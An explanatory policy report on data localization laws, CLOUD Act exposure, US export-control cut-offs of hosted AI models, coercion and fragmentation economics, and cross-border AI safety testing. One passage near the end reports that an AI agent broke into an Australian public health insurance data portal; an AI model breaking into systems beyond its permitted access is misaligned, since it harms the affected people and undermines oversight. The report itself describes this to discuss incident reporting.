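In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about its surveillance of foreigners. The agency collected messages from American internet companies and tapped the cables that carry traffic between countries. Storing data within a country makes tapping harder. It protects much less against an order to a company, which applies wherever the company's servers are.

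After Microsoft refused to give prosecutors a customer's emails stored in Dublin, Congress made explicit in the CLOUD Act of 2018 that American providers have to produce data they control, wherever they store it. In February 2025 Microsoft finished a programme to keep its European customers' data in Europe. Four months later its legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

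Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, points out that people often confuse where data is stored with who can read it and who can be ordered to produce it. Since September 2025, EU law has required cloud providers to publish, for each service, some of the information needed to tell who can be ordered to produce the data. These disclosures are not reassuring for customers of American companies. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, reports on a guide that graded seven of the largest cloud providers on control and found that none had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

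### Russia, India and China

Since September 2015 Russia has required companies that collect Russians' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia, though companies could still send copies abroad. The government said it wanted to protect citizens' data, but the law also made it easier for Russian police and security services to get the data. Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in November 2016 for not complying. In 2020 it fined Facebook and Twitter only 4 million roubles each (about $63,000), and both accepted the fines rather than move their data.

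Russia lost access to LinkedIn and gained little control over the largest foreign platforms, although some other companies moved data there. It has since tightened its rules. Geist notes that foreign hosting and cloud companies have had to open local offices and identify their clients since 2023. Since July 2025, companies may no longer collect Russians' personal data directly into databases abroad.

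India had more success with a narrower rule. In April 2018 its central bank gave payment companies six months to store all Indian payment data only in India, so that the bank would have "unfettered supervisory access". Companies may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking new Indian customers because they had not complied. All three eventually satisfied the bank, and Mastercard could take new customers again after about eleven months. India could enforce the rule because its market was too valuable for the companies to leave and existing cards kept working during the ban.

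China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other "important data" in China and to pass a security review before sending it abroad. Its stated aims include national security and sovereignty over cyberspace. Two laws passed in 2021 extended these controls. One forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval, a direct response to laws like the CLOUD Act. The same law lets China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in trade or investment in data technology.

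Foreign companies mostly complied with China's data localization rules. In February 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, along with the encryption keys, to a state-owned company's data centres in Guizhou. Chinese police no longer had to go through American courts to request data from those accounts. Foreign cloud companies also have to work through Chinese partners. The rules burdened ordinary business so much that in March 2024 China exempted many routine data transfers abroad, such as those for online shopping and staff records.

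### The European court rulings

The EU does not generally require personal data to stay within its borders, but it allows exports only if the data stays protected. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement under which thousands of companies sent data to the United States. In July 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

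Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the European Commission, but they had to check whether the contracts protected the data in practice. In May 2023 the Irish regulator found that Meta's did not. It fined the company 1.2 billion euros and ordered it to stop the transfers.

The United States had meanwhile made a concession with an executive order in October 2022, which limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a court to review complaints from abroad. The Commission approved a third agreement on that basis in July 2023, before Meta had to stop its transfers. An EU court upheld the agreement in September 2025, and the French MP who had brought the case appealed.

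This is the only one of the four cases in which another state changed its surveillance rules. The EU achieved this without a localization law, by putting at risk data transfers that large American companies needed. But the United States made the change by executive order, which any president can revoke.

### How many rules there are, and what they cost

ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigns against data localization rules, counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. A later OECD paper, *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (Del Giovane, López González and Ferencz, 2023), counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Its count is lower because it includes only explicit requirements to store or process data locally. More than two-thirds of these measures combined local storage with a ban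 on transfers.

Newer counts do not measure the same thing as older ones. *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data* (López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz, 2025) identified 124 measures, over half of them likely to hinder trade. Geist found more than 30 countries in the US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers, and about 50% more references to cloud and data localization than in 2025. That list reflects US objections, and it includes Norway and Switzerland, which mainly set conditions on exporting personal data.

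The most careful cost estimate comes from the OECD/WTO study, which surveyed companies in May and June 2022, used past data to estimate how digital restrictions affect trade, and put both results into a model of the world economy. Companies expected a requirement to keep a local copy of data to raise their data-management costs by 16 per cent on average, and by around 55 per cent if transfers were also banned. The table shows the modelled effects on world output if every country adopted the same policy.

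| Policy in every country | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|
| No localization rules | +0.18% |
| Local copy of all data, transfers allowed | close to zero |
| Local storage and a transfer ban in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.56% |
| Local storage and a transfer ban in all sectors | −4.63% |

The study gives inconsistent results for requiring a local copy of data. Its summary reports a loss of less than 0.1 per cent, but its detailed results show a gain of 0.04 per cent. The gain arises because countries that now ban data transfers would be loosening their rules.

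The figures are less precise than they look. Only 85 companies completed the survey, and about 30 per cent of them did not know what localization would cost. The model starts from the economy of 2017, and the paper presents its scenarios as hypothetical. The model gives no value to security or to keeping data from a foreign government, which are the reasons many countries have such rules. The OECD found no gain in customers' trust from localization, partly because storing data in a particular place doesn't necessarily make it safer.

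ITIF's estimates are larger. It estimates that a one-point rise on its scale of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7 per cent and its productivity by 2.9 per cent over five years. Countries that restrict data often restrict other trade too, so these figures can easily include the effects of other policies. The ranking of policies by harm is more reliable than the estimated size of their effects. Storage is a small part of most companies' costs, so keeping an extra copy of data adds little expense, whereas a transfer ban can cut a company off from foreign customers and services.

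Governments can learn little about AI from either estimate. ITIF's figures and the OECD/WTO survey predate ChatGPT, and a hospital that can't send its data abroad may lose access to a foreign model altogether, rather than just pay more for storage.

### Prompts, data centres and keys

Many localization laws cover the data people put in prompts, though few mention prompts themselves. Abu Dhabi restricts sending health data abroad, for example, so a doctor who pastes a patient's record into a foreign chatbot may break the rule. A government could require companies to keep prompts in the country, to run models in local data centres, or to let customers hold the encryption keys.

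The effect of a localization rule for prompts depends on how strict it is. If the rule only requires a local copy, the original still goes abroad, where a foreign agency can read it. If prompts may not leave the country at all, the supplier has to run the model locally, because the model must receive a prompt to answer it. Since 2025 OpenAI has let business customers choose to store their data in places such as Europe, Japan and India, but storing a conversation in Tokyo doesn't by itself mean that the model runs there.

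Running the model locally keeps prompts off international cables, but an American court can still order an American supplier to hand over the data it has kept, which can be a lot. Anthropic said in its June statement that it requires 30 days' retention of customers' data for Fable so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

If customers hold the encryption keys to those stored records, the supplier can only hand over scrambled text. But a model normally needs the prompt in readable form while it works. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can process data in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into, and the customer's software releases the key only after checking that the chip is genuine. This is probably the best protection against spying that a customer of a foreign model can get, provided that the chip has no undiscovered flaw and the supplier keeps no readable copy of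 the answers.

None of these measures protects against a cut-off. The June 2026 directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to switch off Fable for an Austrian even if it ran on servers in Vienna. The customer's key decrypts the customer's data but cannot start the model. Sealed chips could even make a cut-off easier, because a supplier can use them to hide its weights from the owner of a foreign data centre and then refuse to release its own key the next time the machines restart.

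Local hosting might also strengthen Washington's legal position. It is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompts from an American server counts as an export, but copying closed weights to Vienna plainly does. Moving the whole company abroad would not avoid this problem, because its weights, researchers and most of its computers are in the United States, and exporting the weights would have required a licence under the June order.

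### What would survive a cut-off

A model is more likely to stay available when access is restricted if a local company holds the weights and runs them without the supplier's help. France already has similar arrangements for ordinary cloud software. Thales, a French defence company, controls a firm that runs Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own one that runs Microsoft's. Closed AI models can run this way too. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, including servers with no internet connection.

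If Washington then issued another order like June's, the local operator could probably keep using the copy it had, since running a model on one's own computers is not an export. But it would need a licence to get the next version or to pass its copy to another company. An operator with business in the United States might stop using its copy out of caution. The copy would also become outdated, as a downloaded open-weight model does.

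Developers have good reasons to refuse such an arrangement. The weights are their most valuable asset, and each extra holder gives spies another place to steal them. Anthropic would also find it harder to withdraw a model with a dangerous flaw. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is a compromise. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an article that Amazon sponsored, says that data will stay in the EU and that the service will operate independently. Amazon says its European staff could keep the service running if it lost contact with the rest of the company. But Amazon still owns the service, so this protects customers better against a lost connection than against an order to the parent company.

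A contract cannot make a supplier break its own country's law, but it can require the supplier to give notice, refund fees and help the customer move to another model. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The backup is more useful in a short cut-off, because a court case might not finish in time. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement for the weights of an American frontier model.

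Courts help more when the supplier's own government has not ordered the cut-off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days. American law had not required the suspension, so Microsoft was free to reverse it, and it has a large business in India to protect. Anthropic was not free to do the same in June.

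The surest protection is a supplier outside the restricting state's law, but governments need to check what that supplier depends on. A French model that runs in an American company's cloud can still go offline on Washington's orders. A model that runs in a French data centre on chips already bought can't be shut off this way, although its owner may need American permission to buy more. SecNumCloud's ownership limit is useful because it excludes companies that an American order could bind directly. It would also exclude Anthropic, so a ministry that followed it could not use Fable even when access was unrestricted.

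### When suppliers stay away

In the OECD/WTO survey, 8 per cent of companies said that a local storage requirement combined with a transfer ban would keep them out of some markets. That is only about seven companies, but their answer makes sense because much of the cost of entering a market does not depend on its size.

Suppose that a supplier has to run a very large model inside a country and needs 16 chips at each of two sites, in case one fails. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the chips cost about 560,000 dollars a year. Security audits, lawyers and local staff might bring the total to 2 million. If the supplier keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after its other costs, it needs sales of 5 million dollars a year to break even:

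2 million ÷ 0.40 = 5 million dollars

At 20 dollars a month, the supplier would need about 21,000 subscribers, which is one in every 19 people in Iceland but only about one in 4,000 in Germany. It also couldn't use idle Icelandic chips to serve users elsewhere at night, as it could with a shared data centre. If prompts can't leave the country, a supplier that studies attempted jailbreaks at its head office would need reviewers in each country.

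India could make Mastercard comply, but a small country that copies India's rule may lose the supplier instead. There is some evidence of a similar effect for AI. Sun and Trefler, cited by OECD/WTO, found that adopting AI raises the number of foreign users of a digital service about tenfold, but that the gain is only half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. In South Korea, no foreign cloud company has obtained the middle or higher level of the government's security certificate, which requires local systems, local staff and Korean encryption. Public bodies that need that level have to use Korean clouds, whatever AI models foreign clouds offer.

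Localization rules hurt the country that already fears exclusion. If a government requires local hosting because it worries about a cut-off, and the supplier decides not to come, its users go without the model indefinitely instead of for 18 days. The government also faces pressure from the United States. According to Geist, the US trade-barriers report treats sovereign clouds as barriers without mentioning the CLOUD Act, and presents El Salvador as a success because it dropped its requirement to store credit records locally after talks with Washington.

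A government can avoid much of this by requiring local control only for the systems it could not do without, such as those of a grid operator or a tax office, and letting other users choose a foreign model. Those users can still protect their most sensitive data with their own encryption keys, but they will need a fallback from another supplier in case the foreign model is cut off.

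## When retaliation deters and when it splits markets

A government that fears being cut off by a foreign supplier can reduce its dependence on that supplier or threaten to withhold something the supplier's country needs. If enough governments reduce their dependence, the international market fragments into blocs that trade less with each other. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in banking and manufacturing, but much of their reasoning applies to AI.

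### How dependence becomes power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to the shape of economic networks. Companies tend to join the network that others already use, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted faster and safer messages, but the network also gave governments this kind of power.

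A government with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. For example, the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 under American pressure.

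A country with authority over the hub also needs laws and agencies that can order a cutoff. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could demand foreigners' data from its internet companies but had no institution for making those companies cut off another country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force such a cutoff for a hosted AI model. The tool was crude, and the order was in practice "tantamount to a blanket ban", according to CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

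A hub also gives little power if customers can easily avoid it. Farrell and Newman's example is oil, which has too many sellers for any one of them to control the market. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. He notes that nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar, and that Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. Customers can weaken a chokepoint by using several suppliers, but *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, points out that they lose some efficiency by doing so.

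Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to isolate themselves, build alternatives or look for hubs of their own to exploit. After Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought American power would suffer more if allies left, because European countries already control some hubs and could plausibly build others.

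### Why insulation can leave everyone worse off

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their simplest case, one dominant state, the "hegemon", sells a service that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Every other country has a domestic alternative that improves only with domestic use.

Governments move first, by taxing, subsidising or limiting what their own companies use. The hegemon then tells each foreign company to pay or do as it asks, or lose the service. A company accepts if it would keep at least as much as it could earn without the service. The hegemon can therefore demand at most the difference between what the company earns with the service and without it.

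The hegemon gains from widening the difference between what foreign companies earn with its service and what they could earn after refusing it, so it promotes its own service and discourages foreign alternatives. The other governments know that it will take all of that difference. In this simple case, each government does best by subsidising the home alternative and keeping the hegemon's service out altogether.

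A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a country's companies earn 100 with the foreign service and 50 if they lose it unprepared. They earn 70 if their government has spent years building the home alternative and keeping the foreign service out. Without preparation, the hegemon can demand 50 for access, which leaves the companies 50. The government therefore prepares, so the companies earn 70 and the hegemon gets nothing. Together the two sides earn 30 less than if the companies used the foreign service.

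Both could do better if the hegemon credibly promised never to take more than a fifth. The companies would keep 80, more than they get on their own, and the hegemon would get 20. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this result, and suggest that bodies like the WTO serve a dominant state partly by limiting what it can do. The American proposal to let each government judge its own security claims at the WTO would reduce that benefit.

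When countries stop using the service, it becomes less useful to those that remain. If enough leave that companies elsewhere earn 85 with it instead of 100, a country that keeps four-fifths of those earnings has 68, less than the 70 it could earn alone. It then leaves too, and the service becomes less useful again. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Each government protects itself sensibly but ignores the harm to the others, and every country ends up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce anyone.

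Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result of the simplest version. AI models also differ from payment systems. A Polish bank needs its trading partners to be on SWIFT, but it gets little direct benefit from a Brazilian company's use of Claude. AI customers are linked more by shared costs, because each one helps to pay for the next model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If ten countries each train a comparable model, they pay that cost ten times. The paper concludes that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

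#### Why the last few per cent matter

A hegemon's power grows much faster than its market share. In the standard production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing a supplier raises the cost of an input by a factor that depends on the supplier's share of spending and on how easily buyers can switch:

cost factor = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (elasticity − 1))

The elasticity measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers. At an elasticity of 3, losing a supplier with half the market makes the input about 1.4 times as expensive. Losing one with 85 per cent makes it 2.6 times as expensive, and losing one with 95 per cent makes it 4.5 times as expensive. So a country gains more protection by reducing a supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent than by reducing it from 85 to 50 per cent.

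Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could get much of the security they want by diversifying a few inputs, with little overall fragmentation, which is a reason not to try to replace everything. For AI, diversifying chips is more urgent than diversifying models. Engineers can already switch between American and Chinese models for ordinary work, whereas Nvidia's share is in the range where a little diversification helps most.

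The hegemon can pressure either companies or governments. In a second paper from June 2026, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that pressuring companies has an advantage, because a company considers only its own losses. The US rule on remote computing works this way. Data centres that already sell a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by February or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. A Malaysian operator will weigh its Chinese revenue against the chips it might lose, and it has little reason to consider any damage to Malaysia's relations with China.

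### A game between two states

In Clayton and colleagues' theory, only the hegemon can make threats. When two states can cut each other off, a repeated game shows when the threat of retaliation keeps trade open.

Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep exporting technology to each other or to restrict those exports. If both stay open, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one restricts, it gets 5, because it keeps its technology to itself and still buys from the other, which gets 0. If both restrict, each gets 1.

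If they play only once, each does better by restricting whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. Repetition can prevent this. Suppose each country stays open until the other restricts, and then restricts for good. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year, so that at δ = 0.8 a benefit next year counts for 80 per cent of the same benefit now. Staying open pays if

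3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

A country that stays open gets 3 every year, while one that restricts access gets 5 once and then 1 in every later year. Staying open is worth at least as much as restricting when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, staying open is worth 15 and restricting is worth 9, so the threat of retaliation deters restriction.

Now suppose that restricting also makes a country safer, for example by keeping a hacking tool from a rival's army. Add a security gain s in each year that the country restricts:

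3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ (5 + s) + δ × (1 + s) ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ (2 + s) ÷ 4. At s = 1, the government must put a weight of at least 0.75 on the future. At s = 2, the weight would have to be 1, but governments always care somewhat less about next year than about this one. A country with a gain that large gets 3 even when both sides restrict, the same as it gets from openness, so retaliation leaves it no worse off than openness would. A threat to respond in kind can therefore deter a restriction meant to help a country's companies, but not one with a large enough security gain.

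The result depends on how quickly and how hard the other side retaliates. The table shows the minimum weight a country must place on the future to be deterred from restricting access. In the last column, the other side withholds something vital, so the restricting country gets −3 instead of 1 in later years, before adding its security gain.

| Security gain s | Retaliation after one year | Retaliation after two years | Harsher retaliation after one year |
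|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 2 | out of reach | out of reach | 0.50 |

The EU resembles the middle column, since its Anti-Coercion Instrument could take about fifteen months and WTO cases take longer. China is closer to the last column because of its minerals. Its rare-earth licensing in 2025 helped loosen American limits on a second-rate Nvidia chip, but Washington kept its controls on the best chips, presumably because it saw a larger security gain in restricting them.

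The June order against Anthropic does not look like an attempt to give American companies an advantage over foreign rivals, because American companies lost the models too. If officials really saw a large security risk, a European tariff threat probably would not have changed their minds.

### What the game leaves out

Each country in the game always knows what the other has done. In practice, a government might mistake a software fault or a company's own decision for a state restriction. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this each year, and each mistake leads to permanent retaliation, the chance that trade stays open for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

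Governments can limit that risk by retaliating for two years and then reopening. This still deters a purely commercial restriction if the weight on the future is at least 0.62, because the restricting country gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in each of the next two. At s = 1, however, the country gains 3 and then loses only 1 a year, so two years of retaliation can't deter the restriction. Retaliation that is mild enough to allow recovery from mistakes may therefore fail to stop a security measure.

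The game also assumes that everyone knows the security gain. A government that wants to protect its companies has reason to claim a security motive, since others will then expect retaliation to fail. The American delegate warned of this when governments drafted the WTO's security exception in 1947. Outsiders can look for clues to the real motive, such as whether the restriction covers products that rivals already have. Fable's bypass exposed flaws that a freely available Chinese model also found, which made the June order look less useful for security, though not more useful commercially.

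Third countries can sell the restricted country a replacement, which makes restricting less profitable and retaliating less painful. Korean memory makers did this when China banned Micron. Retaliation aimed at one country can also hurt others, as it hurt European and Japanese factories when China limited magnet exports, and those countries may then press either side to stop.

The payoffs are those of governments rather than whole countries, and domestic politics can shift them in either direction. An exporter that loses sales may lobby for openness, as Nvidia did. A minister who expects to leave office next year may give little weight to later consequences, and the next government may drop the policy, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

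### What fragmentation might cost

The best-known estimates compare today's economy with one divided into rival blocs. IMF staff published theirs in January 2023, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP*. The WTO published its estimates in April 2025, during the US-China tariff conflict, as RTÉ reported. The most recent are in the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026).

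| Estimate | Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IMF staff, 2023 | Limited fragmentation | 0.2% of world GDP |
| IMF staff, 2023 | Severe fragmentation | Up to 7% of world GDP |
| IMF staff, 2023 | Severe fragmentation, with technology also split | 8–12% of GDP in some countries |
| WTO, 2025 | Two isolated blocs, long term | 7% of world GDP |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Measures already in place | $213–307 billion a year |
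| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Full split between East and West | 6.4% of world GDP; 10.7% for countries outside the blocs |

The range from 0.2 to 7 per cent mostly reflects how much trade economists assume will stop. The estimates also depend on when they were made. An earlier WTO estimate for two blocs was 5 per cent of real income, according to TRENDS's *WTO says era of de-globalization is closer than it appears*. The WTO advised more caution than usual with its 2025 predictions because the changes in trade policy had no precedent.

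Existing policies reduce growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in rich Western countries and about 0.1 elsewhere, according to the Forum's figures in Daily Excelsior's *Trade and Financial fragmentation spreads beyond rivals as costs mount*. In a complete split, countries outside the blocs would lose most instead. RTTNews' *Geoeconomic fragmentation to cut off upto 7% of global GDP* reports the IMF's explanation that poorer countries would lose knowledge that now reaches them from abroad.

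These figures cover trade in everything from soybeans to cars, so they don't measure the cost of restricting frontier models. Three other estimates deal with AI more directly.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) simulates two economies that invest in each other's AI industries. Political distance makes the investment more expensive. At roughly the level of tension since 2022, the loss is equivalent to 0.42 to 1.02 per cent of lifetime consumption, and at the most extreme level it is about five times as large. The country that lags in AI loses 4 to 8.8 times as much as the leader. In one scenario the leader gains 0.08 per cent, which would weaken its reasons to avoid a split.

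These results depend heavily on whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and nobody knows yet. Toledo and Montes-Rojas also say that most advanced chip packaging is in the Netherlands, when it is concentrated in Taiwan. The mistake does not affect their equations, but it is a reason to check their other facts. More importantly, they study barriers to investment, and a country can receive a lot of foreign investment in data centres and still lose access to a model.

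According to eTrade for all, the WTO's World Trade Report 2025 estimates that AI could raise world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040. Low-income countries would gain 15 per cent if they catch up technologically, but only 8 per cent if they fall further behind. That 7-point gap probably matters more to them than the world average, but it reflects more than access restrictions. Poor electricity and internet connections can hold a country back even when it has access to every model.

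Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the IMF estimate AI's effect on GDP from countries' access to the technology, how many jobs AI could affect and how well prepared each country is. With no restrictions and fast productivity growth, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4 per cent over ten years, according to a summary from RIETI, a Japanese research institute. That is a rough ceiling on what an average country could lose by going without AI. If a substitute provided nine-tenths of the benefit, the loss would be about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The ceiling could be too low, because the IMF assumed that AI would raise productivity by only 2.4 per cent in a decade, and the models of 2026 may do much more.

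### The blocs now forming

Trade already shows signs of a split. American imports from China fell 29 per cent in 2025, while China sent more of its exports to Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to eTrade for all. The share of world trade on equal most-favoured-nation terms was 80 per cent in 2024 and fell in 2025.

In AI, the split is clearest in chips. Nvidia and other American designers supply most of the world, while China orders its state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other allies. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India have since joined. China has no comparable group of chip buyers, partly because Huawei can't yet make enough chips to serve many foreign customers.

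The market for AI models has split less by country than by how people get the models. American companies mostly sell hosted access to closed models, while Chinese companies mostly publish weights or sell cheap access. A business can use both. But Washington now influences who first gets the most capable new American models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts "broad access below the frontier and increasingly selective access at the top". This is already the case with Fable, which foreigners can buy freely, and Mythos, which they generally cannot. China's draft rules would similarly divide access to very large Chinese models, depending on whether the customer holds a copy of the model.

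Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market almost everywhere except China, where Alibaba and Huawei are the main providers. Europe is trying to build a third group of providers for sensitive government work, with its own rules and some of its own companies, but most of the chips are American.

Several large buyers avoid choosing a side between the United States and China. India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, and its subsidised computing programme runs mostly on American chips. But in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host the Chinese DeepSeek model on its own servers. India can do this because the model's weights are open, so it can use the model without sending data to China or depending on a Chinese company to keep it running.

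The Gulf states also combine American chips with Chinese models. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, yet an Emirati team later built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has installed DeepSeek in one of its data centres. The American conditions on the chips govern who can access them, so Gulf companies have so far been able to run Chinese models on them.

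Brazil may have more trouble doing business with both the United States and China. American cloud companies have invested heavily there, and in December 2025 ByteDance's TikTok announced a data centre in the state of Ceará worth about 200 billion reais (roughly 38 billion dollars). Under the November 2026 rule, anyone shipping American AI chips for a Chinese company's use in such a centre would need a licence unless the amount was small. Brazil can still work with both countries, but it can't count on American chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

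Toledo and Montes-Rojas call countries that trade and invest with both blocs "connector" economies. In their simulations, these countries gain while fragmentation is moderate, because investment that can no longer flow directly between the blocs goes through them. The gains shrink as tension grows, because each bloc wants to close the route. The November rule's treatment of Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries is an early example.

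### Exempting allies

A restricting state can try to avoid retaliation by exempting its allies. The US chip controls of October 2022 targeted China, and American allies did not retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment the following year, after American pressure. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far broader and met much more resistance.

That rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits. It largely shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It limited most countries in between to 790 million units of total processing performance each over three years, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s, not counting chips allowed under special permissions for trusted companies.

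Countries in the middle tier protested, including some that considered themselves close allies. The rule favoured only ten of the EU's 27 members, so it treated Poland and Portugal worse than Germany and Spain inside a single market. The European Commission said at once that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia also objected, and Microsoft argued the middle tier would push countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland towards Chinese suppliers. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it said the lower ranking would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

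No government is known to have imposed or prepared countermeasures, so these protests do not show that threats of retaliation work. The new administration disliked its predecessor's rule, American companies wanted the sales, and Trump was about to visit the Gulf, where governments wanted chips. Resentment from allies gave officials one more reason to drop the rule.

Selective exemptions also make collective retaliation harder. The 17 EU members outside the top tier would have been numerous enough to confirm a case of coercion, but they had only about 30 per cent of the EU's population, and confirmation requires 65 per cent. They would have needed support from large countries like Germany and France, which had kept their access and had less reason to risk a dispute. In June 2026 every member lost access at once, so a common response would have been easier to organise if the order had lasted.

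Exempting more countries makes the control easier to evade, because someone can buy in an exempt country and resell or rent to the real target. Officials can reduce this by checking customers and data centres, as the 2025 rule did for trusted companies, or by testing ownership as well as location. The November rule tests both ownership and location, but it exempts American-owned buyers, which gives Malaysia the same complaint that Poland had in 2025 and makes it easier to suspect a commercial motive.

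An exemption also has to be dependable to stop an ally from insulating itself. A bank in Warsaw or Tokyo given access under a list like June's, which Lutnick could change at any time, would still need a fallback. In Clayton and colleagues' theory, the dominant state keeps its customers by limiting its own future choices. A published list with a notice period and a right to appeal would limit those choices more, but it would also make it harder for officials to act quickly when they find a dangerous flaw.

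## Testing, incident reporting and cyber defence across borders

Access restrictions also affect the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities and those who protect banks, hospitals and power grids from hackers. Both groups do much of their work with foreign models and need early access to them.

### What safety cooperation needs

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It learns most about a foreign model by testing it before release with some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Institutes also need shared test methods, or one country can't compare its results with another's. Companies that run critical systems need access to a strong model early enough to find flaws in those systems before attackers do.

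*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers make separate access arrangements for governments, independent testers and cyber defenders, and that there is no agreement on how much access a tester needs. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Governments also need to hear quickly when a model does damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 9 October the new US task force on AI said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That should help the US government find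 out sooner, but nothing public requires it to pass the reports to the affected country. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code of practice sets deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### The institutes' network and the European AI Office

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name, calling the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator, according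 to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, to discuss test methods (AISI, 2026).

The network's joint work has mostly been on testing methods. In its first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method changed the results. Llama's weights are open, so each institute could run its own copy without requesting access. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free program for running tests, which several other national institutes and independent testers use.

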